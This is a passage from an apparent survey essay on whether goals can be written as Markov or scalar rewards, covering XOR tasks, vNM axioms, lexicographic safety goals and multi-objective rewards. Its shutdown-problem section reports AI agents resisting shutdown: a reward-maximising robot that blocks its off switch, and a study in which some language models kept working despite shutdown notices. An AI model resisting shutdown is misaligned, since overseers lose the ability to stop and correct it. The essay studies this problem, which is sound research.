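| Mop | Sweep | Yes | H(mop) + K(sweep) |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | H(sweep) + K(sweep) |
| Mop | Mop | No | H(mop) + K(mop) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to H(sweep) + H(mop) + K(sweep) + K(mop), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest value, the unacceptable policies must have that value too.

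Abel and colleagues call this an XOR task, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". They show that changing the discount or the transitions between states does not help. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but may use any of the four. A Markov reward values actions separately in each state, so it can't make the right action in one square depend on what the robot does in another.

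Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, which lets a transition shrink the gap in value between two futures but never reverse their order. Let A be mopping the kitchen and B be sweeping it. If t is sweeping the hallway, the owner prefers t·A to t·B, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If t is mopping the hallway, the owner prefers t·B to t·A, so u(B) must be greater than u(A). No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

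Yet this owner's preferences are not self-defeating. Assigning a utility of 1 to an evening with one room swept and the other mopped, and 0 to any other evening, gives preferences that satisfy all four vNM axioms. The XOR task is therefore a direct counterexample to line 2 if "coherent" means "not self-defeating", while the nursery example challenges the version of line 1 that ranks only histories.

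The XOR task can be expressed as a Markov reward if the robot remembers one fact, what it did in the hallway. Another solution is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward, which gives several numbers at each step, can characterise that set. Here, one number could count swept rooms and another could count mopped rooms, and the owner would ask for at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal that needs this additional expressive power must violate at least one of the axioms.

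### How often a suitable reward exists

Two hand-picked examples don't show whether such tasks are rare. Abel and colleagues found an efficient way to check whether a reward function can express any particular task. Given the environment and a policy, we can calculate how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in which only the rewards are unknown. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

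For a set of acceptable policies, the method only needs to compare the good policies with the bad ones that differ from some good policy in a single state. Improving the action in one state at a time can lead from any other bad policy to the best one, and that sequence of changes must pass through one of the bad policies already checked. The task may still be long to write down, because even ten states and three actions give 59,049 policies to classify.

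Abel and colleagues applied the test to small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They conclude that inexpressible tasks are more than "manufactured corner cases". The result supports that conclusion for random tasks in tiny environments. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks people want done, because few people want a random set of policies, and the researchers themselves warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

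They also ran a learning experiment in a grid world with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The task was to learn either of two extremely cautious policies, under which the agent never steps directly past the fire but waits for a slip to carry it along. With rewards computed from the task, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the conventional rewards of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, which most designers would have written first, it settled on policies that were close to the acceptable ones but not the same.

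Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Identifying the goal with a reward then makes little sense, because the goal stays the same while the reward that expresses it changes. Alice would have to know which environment Bob was going to be in before she could choose his rewards.

### Other ways to state an objective

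If some goals have no Markov reward, we might look for a more expressive alternative. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov reward. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it could produce every ranking of policies that the other could. They compared entire rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, and a correct ranking of the rest then guides the agent better.

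No single option came out ahead. Each of the following, for instance, can express a task that the others in the list can't:

- reward machines, which base rewards on a finite memory of what has happened;
- linear temporal logic, which classes each run as a success or a failure using terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until";
- limit average reward, which is the average reward per step over an endless run;
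- regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term that depends on the policy itself;
- nonlinear Markov rewards, which transform the return with a nonlinear function.

Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. They advise learning several formalisms and choosing one to suit the task.

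The comparison defines Markov reward with a single fixed discount below 1. So do Skalse and Abate in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), who present their own results as practical consequences of the axiomatic theorems. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary and allow it to equal 1, so their version of the hypothesis covers much of what average reward can express. Whether a coherent goal "has a Markov reward" therefore depends partly on which discounts the definition allows. All 17 formalisms in the comparison also rank every pair of policies, so none of them suits someone who thinks that two policies are not comparable.

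### Coherent parts that do not add up

So far, each goal has belonged to one person. When a robot serves two people, their combined goal can violate at least one of the five axioms even if each person's own goal satisfies all of them.

Suppose two owners share the robot vacuum cleaner, which can do one job a day. Both value a job at 1, but the patient owner multiplies that value by 0.9 for each day of delay, and the impatient owner by 0.5. The robot gives them equal weight, so its utility is the average of theirs.

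| Jobs, on consecutive days | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 2.23 |

A Markov reward for the average would have to satisfy u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is a day with a job. One job is worth 1, so r(t) = 1. Two jobs are worth 1.7, so 1 + γ(t) = 1.7 and γ(t) = 0.7. Three jobs are worth 2.23, so 1 + 1.7γ(t) = 2.23 and γ(t) is about 0.724, which means no single discount fits both cases.

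Changing the weights does not solve the problem either. The third job's contribution to the joint utility is a weighted average of 0.9² and 0.5², but a Markov reward would require it to be the square of the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.5. The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average unless one owner has all the weight, so the only way to get a Markov reward here is to ignore the other owner.

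*Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes the vNM axioms, dynamic consistency (the agent does not reverse its plans just because time has passed) and Pareto indifference (if two lotteries are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall). It derives an impossibility result from these assumptions and concludes that a rational agent with several objectives must allow for non-Markov rewards.

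If the robot weighs its owners equally again every morning, it can avoid using memory, but it may abandon its own plans. Each day it values a job that day at 1, a job the next day at 0.7 and a job the day after that at 0.53. Suppose it can do an ordinary job on Tuesday or a bigger one, worth 1.35 times as much, on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to do the bigger job, which it values at 0.53 × 1.35, or about 0.72, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary job. On Tuesday it values the ordinary job at 1 and the bigger one at only 0.7 × 1.35, or about 0.95, so it drops its plan. Pitis and colleagues connect their impossibility result to procrastination in people, which has a similar pattern.

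To stay consistent, the robot has to change the weights over time. After one day it should multiply the patient owner's weight by 0.9 and the impatient owner's by 0.5, and it must remember the new weights. On Tuesday the ordinary job is then worth 0.7 and the bigger one 0.72, as on Monday. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, extends the impossibility result and proposes a practical remedy of this kind. It needs only one more parameter for each objective, which avoids storing the whole history.

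In this example the two meanings of "coherent" conflict. The version of the robot that discards the past abandons its own plans, and the version that keeps to its plans violates the fifth axiom.

### The defence that the state can always be larger

A defender of the claim can point out that both the XOR task and the shared robot have a Markov reward once the state includes enough of the past. On this view, they lacked one only because the state was badly described. Engineers do add this history to the state in practice, often with little effort.

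But every yes-or-no fact the state has to record doubles the number of situations a learning system must deal with. This is why Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

A larger state also changes the task. In the XOR example, the owner classified four policies, each of which picks an action by room alone. If the robot remembers what it did in the hallway, it can also follow a policy such as mopping the kitchen only if it swept the hallway. There are now eight policies for a single pass through both rooms, and the owner has to decide which of the new ones are acceptable.

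The more serious problem is that the claim becomes trivial if the state may include the whole history. Every goal that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms then has a reward, so the claim is true but adds nothing to their theorem. An informative version would have to limit how much history the state may include, and any fixed limit excludes some goals that are not self-defeating.

Memory repairs only violations of the fifth axiom. It can't supply a comparison the owner has never made, or tell apart two policies that always produce the same history. Goals with strict constraints or absolute priorities can violate the vNM axioms, and adding more memory does not fix that.

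### Reward as a restriction and as a notation

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses the theorem to reason from rewards to goals, whereas the argument at the start of this section goes from goals to rewards. A designer who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey the five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

Their main example is completeness. A walk on the beach and a good breakfast are both worth having, but it isn't obvious that they can be measured on a common scale. A reward function always provides such a scale. If a vacuum cleaner earns +1 for each patch of dirt and −0.2 for each minute of noise, one clean patch is worth five minutes of noise, even if the owner has never compared the two and wouldn't know how.

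Whether a reward can express an incomplete goal depends on the standard used. In the 2021 framework, Alice's ordering can be partial, and a reward expresses it if the reward agrees with every comparison she did make. Gaps in her goal are therefore harmless by this standard, since the reward may rank the options she didn't compare in any way. Bowling and colleagues require the reward to rank policies exactly as the goal does, so by their standard an incomplete goal has no reward. The looser standard is more useful to a designer, but the trained robot may act on a trade-off that was only a by-product of the chosen numbers.

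Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to know what they exclude when they use reward, and to stay open to other languages for describing goals. They do not recommend giving up reward.

Abel and Ho treat reward as notation whose meaning is a preference relation, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing, just as two differently worded sentences can. In their example, a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds a reward for each day's improvement over the day before. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the best strategy is to slow down and improve repeatedly, collecting the reward each time. A runner who gains 5 points for a five-minute improvement should therefore lose 5 for a five-minute setback. The gains and losses then cancel over any such cycle, and the best behaviour is the same as under the original goal.

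On this account, saying that any coherent goal "is" a reward confuses a goal with one way of expressing it. It is accurate to say that some preference relations can be expressed as a Markov reward. People choose that form largely for practical reasons, such as its fit with efficient planning methods. Abel and Ho list eleven goal languages and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward.

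The proposal still doesn't prove line 1 of the argument. Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Two years earlier, writing with Harutyunyan, they called preferences "just another language for characterizing goals" and thought there were probably others.

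## Safety goals that the axioms exclude

Several rules that people might want an AI system to obey each break one of the four vNM axioms, so no utility function represents them, even over complete histories. The coffee goal and the XOR task, by contrast, broke only the fifth axiom.

### Continuity and the rule against irreversible harm

Suppose an owner tells the robot never to risk irreversible harm, whatever it might gain. A designer who works with rewards would probably write this as a large penalty. Finishing the task has a utility of 1, staying in the dock 0 and causing the harm −999,999. If the task carries a probability p of harm, its expected utility is

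(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−999,999) = 1 − 1,000,000p

The expected reward is above zero whenever p is below one in a million, so the robot accepts any smaller risk. A penalty of a billion lowers the threshold to about one in a billion, and no finite penalty removes it. Small risks also add up, so a robot that takes a one-in-a-million risk on each of a million jobs has about a 63 per cent chance of causing the harm at least once.

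The owner's rule breaks continuity. The owner prefers the finished task to the dock and the dock to the harm, so continuity requires some mixture of task and harm that is exactly as good as the dock. Under the rule there is no such mixture, because a mixture is better than the dock if the chance of harm is zero and worse otherwise.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the three axioms other than continuity, expected utility still represents them, but each utility is a list of numbers. We compare these lists lexicographically, which means that the list with the larger first entry ranks higher and later entries only break ties.

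Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's result to agents that act over many steps. They assume completeness, transitivity, independence and a version of memorylessness, under which each event either leaves the ranking of all possible futures unchanged or makes every future equally good. The second possibility covers events that end the task, which the 2022 version of the axiom did not allow. Their main theorem states that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if

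u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ), with u(ε) = 0,

where e is an event and τ is the sequence that follows it. This is the equation from the Markov Reward Theorem, except that u and r are now lists and Γ is a matrix. The matrix is zero for an event that ends the task. Otherwise it rescales each entry by a positive number and may add multiples of higher-priority entries to lower ones, but never the other way round.

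The theorem's list may have to be infinite, not finite as printed, because there are infinitely many possible sequences. For example, a goal under which each extra step matters infinitely more than all the earlier ones satisfies the four conditions but requires an infinite list.

Two numbers are enough for safety. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one catastrophic outcome makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. The catastrophe has the utility (−1, 0) and a safe outcome has (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. In the owner's case, staying in the dock scores (0, 0) and a task with a one-in-a-billion risk scores about (−0.000000001, 1), so the robot stays in the dock. If two tasks carry the same risk, it does the more valuable one.

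Over several steps, the second entry multiplies each step's reward by the chance that the rest of the run is safe. A patch of dirt worth 1, followed by a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, contributes 0.9. In an example from the paper, an agent with four moves faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each time it leaves certain squares. From one square it goes left because that route is safer, giving up the large rewards on the right. From another, where both routes are equally risky, it goes right.

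Much of dynamic programming still works. In a finite environment, if every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1, a policy is optimal from all starting states exactly when it takes a lexicographically best action in each state. The agent therefore never needs to randomise or remember the past to act optimally. This result does not directly cover endless runs under Safety First, where the first diagonal entry is 1 because a catastrophe next year counts as much as one today. When the number of steps is fixed, as in the four-move example, a planner can still work backwards from the last step.

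The usual objection to strict priorities is that they let negligible risks override everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to drive out for a coffee. Staying at home has risks too, since the robot's battery can catch fire in its dock. The robot would have to choose the option with the lower estimated risk, however small the difference. How much cleaning it got done would affect the choice only when the estimates were exactly equal, which they rarely are.

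Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If every dangerous action in the house carries at least a one-in-a-thousand risk, the penalty of 999,999 makes the robot avoid them all.

### Independence and limits on average risk

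A natural compromise is for the robot to clean as much as it can while keeping the probability of harm below one in a million. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sum of another at or above a threshold. The robot can now ignore negligible risks, but its goal violates the independence axiom.

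Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that acts twice, choosing L or R each time. We can call the first reward "task" and the second "safety".

| History | Total task reward | Total safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent wants as much task reward as possible, subject to an expected safety reward of at least 0, and it prefers any lottery that meets this constraint to any that doesn't. Lottery A is a fair coin toss between RL and RR, B gives LL for certain, and C gives RR for certain.

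| Lottery | Expected task reward | Expected safety reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| ½A + ½C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ½B + ½C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The agent prefers A to B, but when we mix each equally with C, it prefers the mixture that contains B. This reversal happens because C is safer than the limit requires, which brings the average safety of the mixture with B up to the limit. The independence axiom rules out this reversal.

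Constrained goals can also violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues' example treats RR as outside the limit, although its safety reward is +1. The argument works if LL replaces RR. Let D be a coin toss between LR and RR, which stays within the limit but earns no task reward. The agent prefers A to D and D to LL. Any mixture of A with LL breaks the limit, however little LL it contains, so no mixture is exactly as good as D.

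The best policy for this agent is to toss a coin between LL and RR. This even mixture earns a task reward of 0.5, whereas RR, the only single history within the limit, earns none. Suppose we try to produce the same behaviour with one reward by adding λ times the safety reward to the task reward. LL then scores 1 − λ and RR scores λ, so LL is better when λ is below ½ and RR is better when λ is above ½. At ½ they tie, and the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted mixture to choosing LL every time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* gives the similar case of an animal that may need to forage only half the time to keep its risk within a survival budget.

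One reply is that a limit on an average does not prevent harm in any particular run. If a safety reward of −1 means a broken vase, the agent's best policy breaks a vase in half of its runs. The agent can also abandon its plans. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether it gets C or a choice between A and B. Before the toss, it plans to choose B. If it then gets the choice, it switches to A, because B on its own is outside the limit. The independence axiom excludes this kind of reversal.

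But sometimes the average is what matters. If a city limits its total emissions, it doesn't matter which vehicle produces them, and the operator of ten thousand robots may have good reason to limit accidents across the fleet. An agent can also carry out its original plan if it remembers that the limit applied to both results of the coin toss.

### When one reward can replace several

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can replace several. They hold the environment and the discount fixed and require the new reward to rank every policy, including randomised ones, exactly as the original goal does. They find that this is possible only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. They compare the result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members'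 utilities.

Four common ways of combining rewards fail this test except in special cases.

| Rule | A single reward works only if |
|---|---|
| Maximise the first reward, and use the others to break ties | the rewards that distinguish between policies all give the same ranking or its exact reverse |
| Maximise whichever reward is lowest | the same reward is lowest under every policy |
| Meet as many thresholds as possible | the choice of policy never affects whether a threshold is met |
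| Maximise one reward once another reaches a threshold | both rewards give the same ranking, or every policy reaches the threshold, or none exceeds it |

The test requires a reward to rank all policies correctly. In a particular house, a large penalty may rank the right policy first and still fail because it misorders the others.

Skalse and Abate also study attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5. Maximising the expected square root of the total reward expresses this preference, since it is about 2.24 for the guaranteed reward and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward with a fixed discount of at least 0.5 produces such a transformation, because if two such rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, their returns differ only in zero point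 and unit. With the square root, the value of the next reward would have to depend on how much the agent already has.

The square-root goal satisfies all four vNM axioms because it is a utility function over histories, so keeping the running total in memory solves the problem. Penalising variance, another common way to discourage risk, violates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent scores each lottery by its mean minus its variance. A certain 3 scores 3, a certain 0 scores 0, and a fair coin toss between them scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75. The agent prefers 3 to 0, so independence requires it to prefer the coin toss to a certain 0, but it prefers the certain 0. Bowling and colleagues attribute the trouble with variance penalties to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state. In their example, the larger state yields a reward with the right best policy, but it can't make the whole ranking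 satisfy independence.

### Goals about what is possible

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

Suppose a living room lies one step below the hallway, and the robot can drive down the step but not up it. If the house has a ramp, the robot can go down and still return, but without one, going down breaks the instruction. A penalty for driving down the step is therefore right only in the house without a ramp. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the modal part makes no difference. To write the reward for a particular house, the designer has to work out every place from which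 the robot can return. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in environments that nobody has mapped.

Modal goals concern what could happen, so they conflict with the assumption that a goal ranks histories, which record only what did happen. The rule against irreversible harm is partly modal too, because harm is irreversible when no available action would undo it. Skalse and Abate think such goals could make an agent more robust. If a simulator underestimates a danger, an agent trained only to avoid the unsafe state has no margin of error. An agent gains one by learning to avoid places from which it could quickly reach that state.

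### Completeness and the off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes deliberately leaving gaps in an AI agent's preferences so that it will not resist being switched off. Such gaps usually look like a defect in a goal. He frames the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

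Thornley proves a theorem about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that the agent does not care in itself whether anyone has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will act to keep the button unpressed if it prefers what it expects to happen that way, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to follow one. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both behaviors only by being indifferent between the two prospects, and a slight improvement to either prospect ends that indifference.

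In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have no preference between any two trajectories in which shutdown occurs after different lengths of time. He later named this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A robot that satisfies it prefers cleaning six patches in an hour to cleaning five in an hour, but has no preference between either one and cleaning ten in two hours. Philosophers call this lack of preference a preferential gap. It can't be indifference, because if the robot were indifferent between the two-hour run and each of the shorter ones, transitivity would make five patches in an hour as good as six.

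Now suppose the robot can spend some of its battery on blocking the off switch.

| Action | Patches if it runs for one hour | Patches if it runs for two hours | Chance of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 4 | 9 | 99% |

A robot that maximises the expected number of patches blocks the switch, because blocking it gives an expected 8.95 patches rather than 7.5. A POST robot has no preference for the longer run, so the higher chance of running for two hours gives it no reason to block the switch. If it compares the actions separately for each run length, leaving the switch alone is better at both lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

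*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent earns the most reward by varying the length at random and pursuing its goal well within each length. The reward is still a single number, although the preferences it is meant to produce have no utility function. The reward depends on what the agent did in earlier runs, so it is not a Markov reward for a single run.

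Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality about length can make an agent give up large gains. He describes later experiments in small grid worlds, in which agents trained this way collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run and chose almost evenly between lengths. In one of his examples, the agent can press a button to extend a run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because usefulness is scored separately for each length. The neutral agent does lose coins, but this results from the same indifference to a longer run that is meant to keep it from resisting shutdown. A separate objection, that incomplete preferences expose an agent to money pumps, belongs to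 the debate about whether capable agents must maximise expected utility.

### Incomplete preferences in people, priority for the command

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safety requires incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the people the AI serves. In their model, a robot learns what a person wants from the person's choices. It can then act, do nothing or defer to the person, who may switch it off. They prove that the robot always has reason to defer to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot needs to represent its uncertainty about what that person wants.

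People who train language models often have to say which of two answers is better. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat this inconsistency as a mistake, which weakens its reason to defer to that person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system should be able to represent "I cannot compare these" as a reasonable response.

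For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues recommend a lexicographic goal, a list with obedience to the person's command to stop or continue in the first entry and the value of the robot's tasks in the second. They first consider adding a finite bonus for obedience to the value of the tasks, but the bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 100, a robot with eleven tasks left can gain more by ignoring the command. With an infinite bonus, the robot couldn't tell a good task from a bad one, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2.

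A finite bonus fails if the total value of the tasks has no upper limit, but if there is a limit, a bonus above it is enough. The paper argues that "shut down when told" suits strict priority better than "do not kill", because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But in the paper's model, the robot directly chooses whether to shut down. If its actions only changed the probability that a shutdown succeeded, it would sacrifice any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in that probability, and the problem of negligible risks would return.

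### Whether the off switch needs incomplete preferences

Thorstad disputes how Thornley poses the problem. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat the thing, but it drops it when told to. The dog's preference before the command does not determine what it prefers afterward. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem likewise describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop.

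A shutdown request gives the agent evidence that continuing might be disastrous, and it also becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about what people want can prefer stopping to continuing after a request, and continuing to stopping otherwise. It then cares whether it tampers with the button after a request, which contradicts one of Thornley's assumptions. Such preferences can be complete and satisfy all four vNM axioms, since they only require the utility of a history to depend on whether it contains a request.

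Thorstad criticises the argument that an AI system on course to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to switch off. He thinks it needs a further premise, that the agent cares too little about human preferences to respond even to an emphatic warning. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models continued with a series of maths problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, despite a notice that their next request would shut them down. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

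The dog example shows that a theorem about preferences before a request does not settle what happens after one. It is weaker evidence that an agent will allow the request. In Thorstad's model, the person decides before the agent acts whether to ask, which leaves out an agent that hides its mistakes so that nobody sees a reason to ask. Thornley's proposal is meant to cover that case, because an agent with no preference for longer runs gains nothing by hiding mistakes to avoid a request.

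### Giving up the goal or the axiom

When a safety goal violates one of the four axioms, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not settle whether the goal is irrational or the formalism is too narrow. Bowling and colleagues describe violating an axiom as the "cost" of using more expressive goals. Shakerinava and colleagues start from a goal that breaks continuity and look for mathematics that fits it. Subramani and colleagues also found objectives that no utility function over trajectories can express, but they leave open whether it could be reasonable to hold them.

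Whether to keep or change a goal that violates the axiom depends on the goal. An agent that penalises variance can turn down a chance of gain that carries no risk of loss, which is a good reason to change its goal. A limit on total accidents across a fleet violates the same axiom, but the operator may care about exactly that total, which is a reason to keep the limit and use constrained methods.

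Some representation theorems hold even when an axiom is given up. Hausner's theorem drops continuity, and in 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness. A designer can therefore often find a theorem that fits the goal, but still has to choose the goal, for example by deciding whether a robot should refuse every task with a one-in-a-billion risk.

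## The claim that scalar reward is enough

A scalar reward is a single number rather than a list of separate scores for several objectives. The best-known case for it is a DeepMind paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposes that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and language, develops because it helps an agent to earn as much reward as it can. A squirrel that tries to keep its hunger down, for instance, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other animals that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn to encourage children to make less mess.

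### Three claims behind the slogan

Someone who says that reward is enough may have any of three claims in mind.

- The expression claim: a single number at each step can express any goal.
- The intelligence claim: an agent that maximises a single number in a rich environment will develop intelligence.
- The control claim: a single number is enough to make a system do what people want.

Silver and colleagues argue for the intelligence claim. In a footnote, they distinguish it from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is the expression claim. They also intend a stronger claim than that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence. They hypothesise that an agent learns language without being rewarded for it, because it needs language to earn a different reward. For example, an agent that earns +1 for each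 round pebble it collects would have to find pebble beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help, and might end up running a pebble-collecting company.

Silver and colleagues cite as part of their evidence AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier move. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, without any separate reward for these skills. Silver and colleagues admit that Go is far narrower than the world animals live in. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and only conjecture that powerful learning agents will become generally intelligent in practice. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says it is repeatedly asserted instead of supported with evidence. Lecture slides from McGill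 University describe the paper more modestly, as a thought experiment.

A representation theorem can't settle this dispute. The pebble collector's goal satisfies all five axioms, since +1 per pebble is a Markov reward. Whether the agent would learn about tides depends on its environment and its learning algorithm, and the theorem covers neither. The intelligence claim could be true even if most goals couldn't be expressed as a reward, because it requires only one goal that can.

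The control claim also does not follow from the intelligence claim. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, so a designer who wants intelligence need not choose the reward carefully. If they are right, a system rewarded for collecting pebbles could be as capable as one rewarded for looking after patients. A system's intelligence would then be no evidence that it was given the right reward.

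The theorems support the expression claim only for goals that satisfy the four vNM axioms. These axioms are enough because, in the setup of Silver and colleagues, the environment issues the reward and can respond to the whole history, so the reward need not be Markov. For the same reason, the coffee machine and the XOR task are not objections to scalar reward as such. The objections come from goals that break a vNM axiom, such as a ban on any risk of irreversible harm or a limit on average risk. Silver and colleagues mention that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities, which is true for the square-root goal but not for a penalty on variance.

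### Several objectives in one number

*Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2021 reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, objects to the assumption that the reward can be a single number. It proposes using a vector instead, a list with one entry for each objective. Some of its arguments are about what a scalar can express and others are about what is practical or safe, and the two kinds need different answers.

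Silver and colleagues pointed out that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues first reply that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises between objectives. Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner scores each evening for cleanliness and for quiet, and the robot has three plans.

| Plan | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all evening | 10 | 0 |
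| Stay in the dock | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep slowly | 4 | 4 |

The owner wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible, so sweeping slowly is best. But if cleanliness has a weight of w and quiet a weight of 1 − w, the first plan scores 10w, the second scores 10(1 − w), and sweeping slowly scores 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the robot sweep slowly.

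This shows that a weighted sum is too narrow, but not that every scalar reward is. The owner could give the robot a single reward at the end of the evening, equal to the lower of the two scores, and it would rank the three plans correctly. This reward is not Markov, because it depends on everything the robot did that evening. The criticism still applies to Markov rewards, because *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that one Markov reward can replace several only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum.

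After a small change to the goal, no scalar reward can represent it, with or without memory. Suppose the owner wants to maximize the lower of a plan's two expected scores. Tossing a coin between vacuuming all evening and staying in the dock gives expected scores of 5 and 5, which beats sweeping slowly, yet vacuuming or staying in the dock alone is worth 0. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a coin toss between two equally good plans to be exactly as good as either. Whether a reward can represent the goal therefore depends on whether the owner wants the two scores balanced within each evening or on average.

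Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic goals, which no single number can represent because they violate continuity. This is a real case of inexpressibility, but it covers only people who would accept no trade at all between the objectives.

### Changing priorities and keeping watch

The next argument concerns people changing their minds. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each patch of dirt it cleans and loses 0.2 for each minute of noise. Then a baby arrives, and the owner raises the noise penalty to 1.

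| Plan | Patches | Minutes of noise | Reward before the baby | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 20 | 6 | −10 |
| Gentle | 7 | 8 | 5.4 | −1 |

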